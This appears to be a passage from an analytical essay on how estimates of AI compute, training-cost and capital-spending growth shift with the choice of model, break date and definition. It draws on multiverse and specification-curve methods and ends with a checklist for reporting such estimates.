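The unit of measurement can matter more than either correction. H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that many AI models use. Li also measured how much work the chips could do when running AI agents, which depends on more than peak speed. That capacity grew 4.6x in a year, while peak computing power grew 2.6x. An analyst who switched units partway through a series could report that growth had sped up sharply with no change in chip sales.

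### The largest machines

Epoch AI tracks the largest AI supercomputers and data centers to measure how much computing power a developer can use in one place, which a global total can't show. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months since 2019, or 2.5x per year, according to Epoch AI. The record for a single data center has grown faster, at 3.3x per year since August 2024.

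The growth rate for supercomputers matches the recent growth rate for chip sales, but it covers a longer period and a different quantity. The data center rate matches the older estimate for chip sales. Neither match is evidence that the trends share a cause.

The difference between 2.5x and 3.3x isn't good evidence of a speed-up either. The data center trend is based on ten records in less than two years. Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and opening dates within its estimate of their errors and refitted the line 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the results ran from 2.3x to 5.1x per year.

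In such a short series, the start date affects the growth estimate. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record on 11 August 2024 with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Three weeks later xAI's Colossus 1 reached 100,000. By late May 2026 the record had risen to 760,000, at Meta's Prometheus site. Growth to Prometheus was 3.5x per year measured from Papillion and 3.2x measured from Colossus 1.

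Epoch AI starts its series in August 2024 because its data probably don't cover the largest sites before then. It says this is when the investment boom began to deliver finished data centers. The series begins after most of the change an analyst would want to test, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's release led to faster construction.

The choice of end date will soon affect the estimate as well. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 holds the current record, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects no much larger site until the second half of 2027. If that is right, a series from August 2024 to the end of September 2027 would show growth of about 2.5x per year. Epoch AI also expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, so extending the series by three months would raise the rate to 3.1x per year.

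The data center record grows more slowly when measured in electrical power instead of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record in power doubles every ten months, which is growth of 2.3x per year. The rest of the growth in capacity comes from newer chips, which do more computing per watt.

### What a training run costs

Cottier and colleagues found that training costs had grown 2.4x per year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. They used 45 models chosen by the running top 10 rule. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives 3.5x per year, without a start date or method. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply costs by 80 and the higher one by 525.

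Epoch AI also publishes cost estimates for individual models, in 2023 dollars, from Google's GNMT in September 2016 to Grok 4 in July 2025. Fitting lines to different parts of that list shows how much the estimated growth rate can change with the start date and the choice of models.

| Models included | Number | Growth in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models since September 2016 | 59 | 2.7x |
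| All models since 2020 | 38 | 4.6x |
| Language models since 2020 | 33 | 4.0x |
| Five largest language models at each release, since 2020 | 28 | 3.9x |

Starting in 2020 raises the rate from 2.7x to 4.6x per year. Choosing only the largest language models then lowers it to 3.9x, with a 90% interval of about 3.1x to 4.9x. That interval includes the dashboard's 3.5x but not the original 2.4x, so the later start could explain most of the difference between Epoch AI's two figures. (The ranking in the last row uses only models with a cost estimate, so it leaves out some large models.)

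The dashboard's other figures lead to a similar rate. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x per year since 2023. If training became cheaper at the same pace, the 5x annual growth in compute would make costs grow 5 / 1.49 = 3.4x per year.

It is less clear whether cost growth sped up in 2020. The 21 models before 2020 give a rate of 1.8x, but the 90% interval runs from about 1.0x to 3.5x. That period also includes AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five, which make the early years look expensive and uneven because their estimated costs of $600,000 and $4 million were far above those of most models at the time.

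A few doubtful estimates also affect the later period. The list gives a cost of $4,000 for LUKE, a 2020 language model, and $50,000 for Microsoft's Turing-NLG, although Turing-NLG used slightly less compute. ViT-G/14, a 2021 vision model, also has an estimated cost of $4,000. Leaving out LUKE and ViT-G/14 lowers the rate for all models since 2020 from 4.6x to 4.0x.

The growth rate for the most expensive run also depends on where the series ends. Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026. Grok 4 had already set the record by July 2025, so the rate is 2.7x per year if the series ends there and 2.0x if it includes the following year, when no run set a new record.

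### Which costs to count

These estimates use amortized cost, which charges a training run for only part of the hardware's price:

cost of a run ≈ price of the hardware × length of the run / service life

A developer that uses a $1 billion cluster for three months of its four-year life would count about $63 million of the cluster's cost, plus energy and other running costs.

The formula shows why the cost of a run can grow faster than the price of the machine. The purchase cost of leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.9x per year, doubling every 13 months. If training runs also get 1.4x longer each year and service life stays the same, the amortized cost of a run grows 1.9 × 1.4 = 2.7x per year. Counting the full price of the machine instead would miss the growth from longer runs.

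Assuming a service life of two years instead of four doubles the estimated hardware cost of every model but doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate changes only if service life changes over time. If service life really fell from four years to two between 2016 and 2025, an analyst who assumed it was constant would understate annual growth by about 8%. Costs that appeared to grow 2.4x per year would really have grown 2.6x.

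Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* puts research staff at 29–49% of the total cost of developing a few leading models such as GPT-4, hardware at 47–67% and energy at 2–6%. Including staff costs lowers the growth trend if they rise more slowly than hardware costs. For example, if hardware and energy initially made up 60% of costs and grew 2.4x per year, while staff made up 40% and grew 1.5x per year, the total would grow 2.1x per year over the next two years.

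Different methods can also give very different cost estimates for the same model. The outside estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, which Sevilla and colleagues used, is almost 60 times Epoch AI's current figure. A series that combined early costs from one source with later costs from another could show almost any growth rate.

### Capital spending since 2023

Capital spending, or capex, is what companies spend in a given period on assets that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment and servers. The largest cloud companies publish it every quarter, so its data have fewer gaps than the data on training compute, but it covers much more than AI.

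Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, an increase of 66%. The totals include equipment the companies acquired through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit.

Spending in 2023 can be calculated from the growth rates in the same review. For Amazon, the table counts only the cloud business, AWS, because the rest of the company's spending includes warehouses and trucks. Figures are in billions of dollars. Those for 2026 are company guidance, except the AWS figure, which is Platformonomics' estimate.

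| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 27 | 53 | 97 | over 150 |
| Google | 32 | 53 | 92 | 180 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 125 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | over 140 |
| Total | 128 | 221 | 378 | about 595 |
| Growth | | 1.7x | 1.7x | 1.6x |

Spending by this fixed group grew about 1.7x per year after 2023, but much more slowly during 2023. Microsoft's spending rose 45% that year, but AWS and Meta cut theirs and Google's was roughly flat. Even if those three had spent only as much in 2022 as in 2023, the group's total for 2022 would have been about $115 billion, so spending grew at most about 1.1x in 2023.

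Because spending was flat in 2023, the estimated speed-up depends on whether an analyst splits the series at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, or a year later. Spending grew 1.7x per year from 2023 to 2025 but at most about 1.5x per year from 2022 to 2025, so the earlier split gives a smaller speed-up. Part of the 1.7x could be spending that the companies put off in 2023.

The later split, at the end of 2023, makes practical sense because it allows for a delay between ChatGPT's release and the rise in spending. Platformonomics notes that Google took more than a year after the release to increase its infrastructure spending substantially, even though it already had data centers around the world and experienced buyers. But the flat year is also visible in the data, so an analyst who chose the date after seeing it would need to use the stricter test for a searched break.

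Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gives a similar rate of 70% per year for the same companies plus Oracle. Its trend starts at GPT-4's release in March 2023, during the flat year, which favors a steep slope. Continuing that trend would bring spending to $770 billion in 2026. Company statements and analysts' forecasts pointed to somewhat less, as in Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026). In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that spending was still on track with Epoch AI's projection.

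A split at 2020 requires a longer comparison. S&P Global (2026) measures the five companies' share of all capital spending by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The share rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, which means the five companies' spending grew about 1.23x per year relative to that of the other companies in the index. Analysts expect the share to reach 52% by 2028, which would raise the relative rate to 1.36x. That speed-up depends on a forecast, and figures for only 2020 and 2025 can't show when the share began to rise faster.

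The four companies' cumulative capex since 2001 grew about 1.35x in 2025, to $1.6 trillion, while their annual capex grew 1.66x. The cumulative total grew more slowly because the companies had already spent more than a trillion dollars over many years. The stock of chips, by contrast, grew faster than annual additions in 2025.

### What capital spending leaves out and lets in

Adding Oracle makes little difference to a total this large. Platformonomics estimates that Amazon and Microsoft each increased their spending in 2025 by about as much as Oracle had spent in its history. But restricting the series to large cloud companies leaves out a slower-growing part of the market. According to Epoch AI, the five companies owned 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Combining those shares with the chip totals gives annual growth of 3.5x for the five companies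 and 2.9x for all other owners.

Capex totals that include non-AI spending usually understate the growth in AI spending. In 2025, capex grew 81% at AWS but about 26% in the rest of Amazon. Counting all of Amazon rather than just AWS lowers the four-company growth rate from 71% to 66%.

The effect was probably larger in 2023. Nvidia's data center revenue rose by more than $32 billion in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2023, while capex at the four companies rose by at most about $13 billion. Other customers bought some of those chips, but the figures suggest that the large companies also cut other spending to pay for AI hardware. A surge in AI spending can therefore be clear in chip sales but not in total capex.

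An estimate of growth in AI spending based on total capex depends equally on the AI share of capex at the start and end of the period, and both shares are uncertain. The research firm CreditSights estimates that about 75% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 would go to AI infrastructure, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals. If the share had been 40% in 2023, AI spending would have grown about 2.1x per year, compared with 1.7x for all capex. If it had already been 75% in 2023, AI spending would also have grown 1.7x per year.

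Accounting rules also affect which spending is counted. About a quarter of Microsoft's capex in 2025, or $29 billion, came through finance leases, which some published totals omit. Meta's Hyperion data centers belong to a separate $27 billion company in which Meta holds a 20% stake, so most of that project doesn't appear in Meta's capex. If more companies use such arrangements, reported capex will understate growth in the data centers they use. Epoch AI avoided one source of inconsistency by building its series from cash spending and new finance leases in company filings instead of using each company's own definition of capex.

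Adjusting for general inflation of 3% per year would lower spending growth from 1.7x to about 1.65x per year. Adjusting for chip performance per dollar has a much larger effect. That performance is rising 1.49x per year, so if spending on chips grew 1.7x per year, the computing power purchased would grow about 2.5x per year, in line with the recent growth in chip sales.

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Computing power therefore grew during the 2023 surge mainly because spending rose, while later growth also came from better chips. An analyst who split both series at the end of 2023 would find that growth in capital spending sped up afterward while growth in chip sales slowed.

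## Reporting a growth estimate so that others can check it

To check a claim that compute is growing 5x per year, readers need to know which models it covers, when the series starts and ends, and how much the rate changes under other reasonable choices. Analysts can provide all of this from the data they already have, starting with a model selection rule that suits the question.

### Matching the rule to the question

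| Question | What to count | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How large will the next record training run be? | The running top 5 or top 10 | A growth rate, projected from a model close to the trend line |
| What does it cost to compete at the frontier? | The tenth-largest model at each date | That model's cost and how fast it is rising |
| How much computing power will the industry need? | Chips sold and installed | The stock and the yearly additions |
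| How many models will a law cover? | Every model above the law's threshold | A count for each year |

The largest model isn't always the best one, so forecasts of the largest model's compute and the best model's compute need separate data series. GPT-5, for example, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI describes this as part of a trend in which the compute of state-of-the-art models grew more slowly than people had expected a year earlier.

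The number of models a law will cover depends not only on the growth rate but also on how many models developers release and how widely their compute varies. In their 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning simulated the distribution of future models and counted those above each compute threshold. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP (90% intervals), with the number of new models crossing each threshold rising every year. But when they counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

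The same growth can produce both results. For example, suppose developers release 40 models a year, the models' compute has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM), and every developer increases compute 4x per year. The fixed threshold starts 3 OOM above the typical model, and the moving threshold stays 2.25 OOM above it.

| Year | New models above the fixed threshold | New models above the moving threshold |
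|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 13.8 | 2.7 |

The yearly count of models above the fixed threshold rises 15-fold in four years, although compute never grows faster than 4x per year. The count rises by more each year until the typical model reaches the threshold, then levels off as it approaches 40. A rapid rise in the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore not evidence that compute growth has sped up.

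Forecasts of these counts also vary with their assumptions. Epoch AI based its forecast on investment and on how developers divide their compute among models. It projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those figures gives about 45 in 2028, which is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range.

### Running every defensible choice

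Even after settling on a question, an analyst still has to make choices such as where to start the data and how to treat outliers. Psychologists face similar choices when they prepare survey data. *Increasing Transparency through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) recommends listing the reasonable options at each step, running the analysis on every consistent combination and showing all the results. The paper calls the full set of possible datasets a multiverse.

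Steegen and colleagues tried this on a study that reported a link between women's fertility during the menstrual cycle and their religiosity, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. The original result was statistically significant (p = 0.012). They found five choices that the researchers could reasonably have made differently, such as which days of the cycle to count as fertile. These choices gave 180 combinations, 120 of which were consistent. The result was significant in only seven of the 120.

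A multiverse analysis can also identify which choices matter. In a second study with more participants, the link with religiosity was significant in 88 of 210 combinations of choices, and its significance depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". A clearer survey question would have removed that choice and cut the number of combinations by two thirds. Similarly, if developers published their training compute figures, analysts would no longer have to choose between rival estimates.

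Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a closely related method. A specification is one complete set of choices. The analyst runs every reasonable specification, plots the estimates from lowest to highest, and marks below each one the choices that produced it. (FORRT's *Multiverse analysis*, an entry in a glossary of research methods, notes that multiverse analyses usually use a histogram and a grid of tiles instead.)

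Simonsohn and colleagues include a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. Their main example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They ran 1,728 specifications and got estimates ranging from one fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant.

They also test all the specifications together. They repeatedly shuffle the hurricanes' names, which removes any real link with deaths, and rerun every specification each time to see how often chance alone produces results as strong as the real ones. Shuffling release dates would destroy the growth trend itself, so an analyst of compute would have to simulate series with steady growth, run every specification on each, and count how many show a speed-up.

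For training compute, a modest version might use:

- four selection rules: all notable models, the running top 10, record-setting models and the top 10 language models
- four break dates: 2012, 2018, 2020 and November 2022
- a kink or a jump at the break
- two end dates
- the AlphaGo programs kept or dropped.

That makes 128 combinations. Only 104 remain, because the AlphaGo choice doesn't apply to language models and there are too few early language models to test a break in 2012 or 2018. A computer can fit all 104 in minutes.

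### Why a date picked from the chart counts as a search

The stricter thresholds for searched break dates often apply even when an analyst tests only one date. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that the p-value from a single test is misleading if different data would have led the researcher to run a different test.

Gelman and Loken discuss the same research on fertility and politics, which reported that ovulation made single women more liberal and married women more conservative. They point out that the opposite pattern would also have fit the theory, as would an effect on all women. The number of possible findings matters even if the researchers didn't try all these comparisons.

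An analyst who sees a chart of compute data bend in late 2022 might test for a break at ChatGPT's release. If the chart had bent in 2020, the analyst would probably have tested GPT-3's release instead, or AlphaGo if it had bent in late 2015. If growth were steady and the analyst could choose among five such landmarks, the probability that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, assuming the tests were independent. Because tests on the same series overlap, the true probability is lower, but still well above 5%.

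Writing down the break date before the data arrive solves this problem, but Steegen and colleagues note that it still produces only one result and doesn't show how much that result depends on the other choices. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest committing in advance to the entire set of specifications instead.

### Weak specifications in the grid

One objection to a grid is that it gives poor specifications as much space as good ones. If half the cells come from poor specifications, the spread of results exaggerates the uncertainty. An analyst could also add poor specifications on purpose to make an unwelcome finding look fragile.

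In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn that multiverse analysis, which Gelman helped to introduce, can create an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common result is the most likely to be correct. How often a result appears depends on which options the analyst listed, and many of the analyses share the same data. For example, Epoch AI's sixteen tests of the running top N all favored a break, but they amount to little more than one finding because they share data.

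Rohrer and colleagues also describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other questioned some of the first team's choices and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being. The specification curves didn't settle the dispute because the teams disagreed about which specifications to include.

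One remedy is to judge each option before seeing the results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, built a system in which one AI agent lists the possible choices in a published study and another removes the invalid ones, using Simonsohn and colleagues' criteria. A third agent then runs the analysis, and a fourth checks the work. They applied the system to ten papers, with 1,755 estimates in total, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. In three of the papers, the system rated the original study's main choice invalid.

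This makes a large grid easy to run and keeps the quality judgments separate from the results, but it doesn't make those judgments correct. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and found that the agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had. Someone who knows the subject should therefore check the list for missing options.

For compute growth, this kind of screening would remove comparisons of two famous models, segments with only a few points, and figures that have since been corrected. The remaining specifications still don't all estimate the same quantity, so an average of the growth rates for the running top 10 and for all notable models would describe neither group. It makes more sense to read the grid one selection rule at a time.

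### The published results in one grid

The grid below sorts published results by selection rule and break date. It shows a speed-up or slow-down only where the evidence clearly favors a change within about a year of the break date. "No clear change" means that analysts tested the date, or searched a period that includes it, without finding a reliable break.

| Models counted | 2012 | 2018 | 2020 | November 2022 |
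|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | Speed-up | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Running top 10 | Not estimated | Slow-down | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Within a factor of ten of the record | Not estimated | Slow-down | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Record-setting models | Not estimated | Not estimated | No clear change | No clear change |
| Notable language models | Not estimated | Not estimated | No clear change | No clear change |
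| Running top 10 language models | Not estimated | Not estimated | Slow-down | Not estimated |
| Google DeepMind's top models | Not estimated | No clear change | Not estimated | No clear change |

The 2012 speed-up comes from Sevilla and colleagues, and the slow-down among models within a factor of ten of the record comes from Lohn. The results for record-setting models compare growth rates between individual records, using Epoch AI's compute figures. That row leaves out the stall that Lyzhov reported after 2018, because that finding relied on the old estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The other results come from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis.

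One Epoch AI search for a kink in the trend for all notable models covers three of the dates. The best kink scored worse than a straight line, and a kink in 2020 or November 2022 can't have fitted better than the best one.

Some of the gaps matter less than they seem to. The running top 10 grew faster up to June 2020 than over the whole period, so splitting the series in 2020 would almost certainly show a slowdown. But most of that slowdown would be the one from 2018, so treating it as separate would mostly count the same change twice.

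For Google DeepMind, estimated growth after a 2018 break is 3.5x per year if the fitted line has a kink and 5.2x if it has a jump, compared with 4.9x for a single straight line. An analyst who published only one of the two fits with a break could report either a slow-down or a slight speed-up.

The most important missing estimate is the growth rate of the running top 10 after November 2022, because forecasts of the next record run depend on it. Epoch AI's 2024 data end too soon after ChatGPT's release to estimate this rate. Its current 5x rate comes from a single trend line, so it doesn't separate growth after November 2022 from earlier growth.

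### Comparing two growth rates

Analysts can miss a real change in growth if they only check whether the intervals for the rates before and after a break overlap, as they often do. Suppose growth was 4x per year before the break, with a 90% interval of 3.2x to 5.0x, and 6x per year afterwards, with a 90% interval of 4.8x to 7.5x. The intervals overlap, but if the two estimates are independent, the later rate is 1.5 times the earlier one, with a 90% interval of about 1.1 to 2.1. This interval excludes 1, which is evidence that growth sped up.

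It is better to estimate the difference between two growth rates directly. Epoch AI did this when it calculated compute growth in two ways, once from training compute (4.17x per year) and once from the number of chips, chip speed and training time combined (4.27x per year). It recalculated both rates and the gap between them in each bootstrap resample. The gap's 90% interval ran from −0.4 to 0.7, so the two estimates agreed within the error. The same procedure works for comparing growth rates before and after a break.

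Readers also need to know which assumptions affect the estimate most. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR forecast when AI systems could complete month-long software tasks. One chart has a row for each source of error, showing the range of forecast dates from 10,000 random changes to the data. Jaffe and Sherburn did something similar for the measure on which they had found no significant break. When they cut the computing budget in their test from 40 hours to 5, the doubling time fell from 14.6 to 10.5 months, a large change but still within their original interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months.

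### Checking a surprising claim

*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between countries, reports that the median training compute of notable models grew 48x from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35x from 2024 to 2025. It attributes the first increase to the rapid development of large language models and uses the 1.35x rate in its later comparisons.

The paper's table gives no intervals, but a reader can estimate them roughly. With 40 models in each year and a scatter of 1.8 orders of magnitude, the 90% interval for the ratio of two yearly medians extends about a factor of 7 in either direction. For the 1.35x estimate, that interval runs from about 0.2x to 9x, which includes the long-run rate of 4x to 5x.

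The 48x increase is too large to be noise alone, so the next step is to check the mix of models. In Epoch AI's table, the median for language models rose only 16x over the two years, or about 4x per year. The 2025 median is almost the same for language models as for the paper's full sample, at about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the 2023 median for the full sample was only a quarter of the language-model figure. Most likely, the 2023 sample includes many small models from other fields and the later samples include few, partly because small models take longer to enter the database.

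Using a different definition can also change a forecast substantially. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* projects growth of 3.5x per year, from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 to about 10³¹·⁴ FLOP in 2035. Using the 5x rate for the top five language models gives 10³²·⁸ FLOP in 2035, which is 25 times as much.

### A checklist for growth estimates

- State the selection rule in full, with the date of the data.
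- For a top-N rule, give N and the result for at least one other value.
- Give the first and last dates of the series, and leave out any unfinished final period.
- Explain why the series breaks where it does, and whether anyone chose the date after seeing the data. If so, use the thresholds for a searched date.
- Name the outliers and give the result with and without them.
- Give an interval for the growth rate on each side of the break.
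- Test the difference between the two rates directly.
- List the large models that have no compute figure, and say where you looked for them. Epoch AI, for example, checked two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models.
- Repeat the estimate under one rival definition, and publish the result even if it disagrees.
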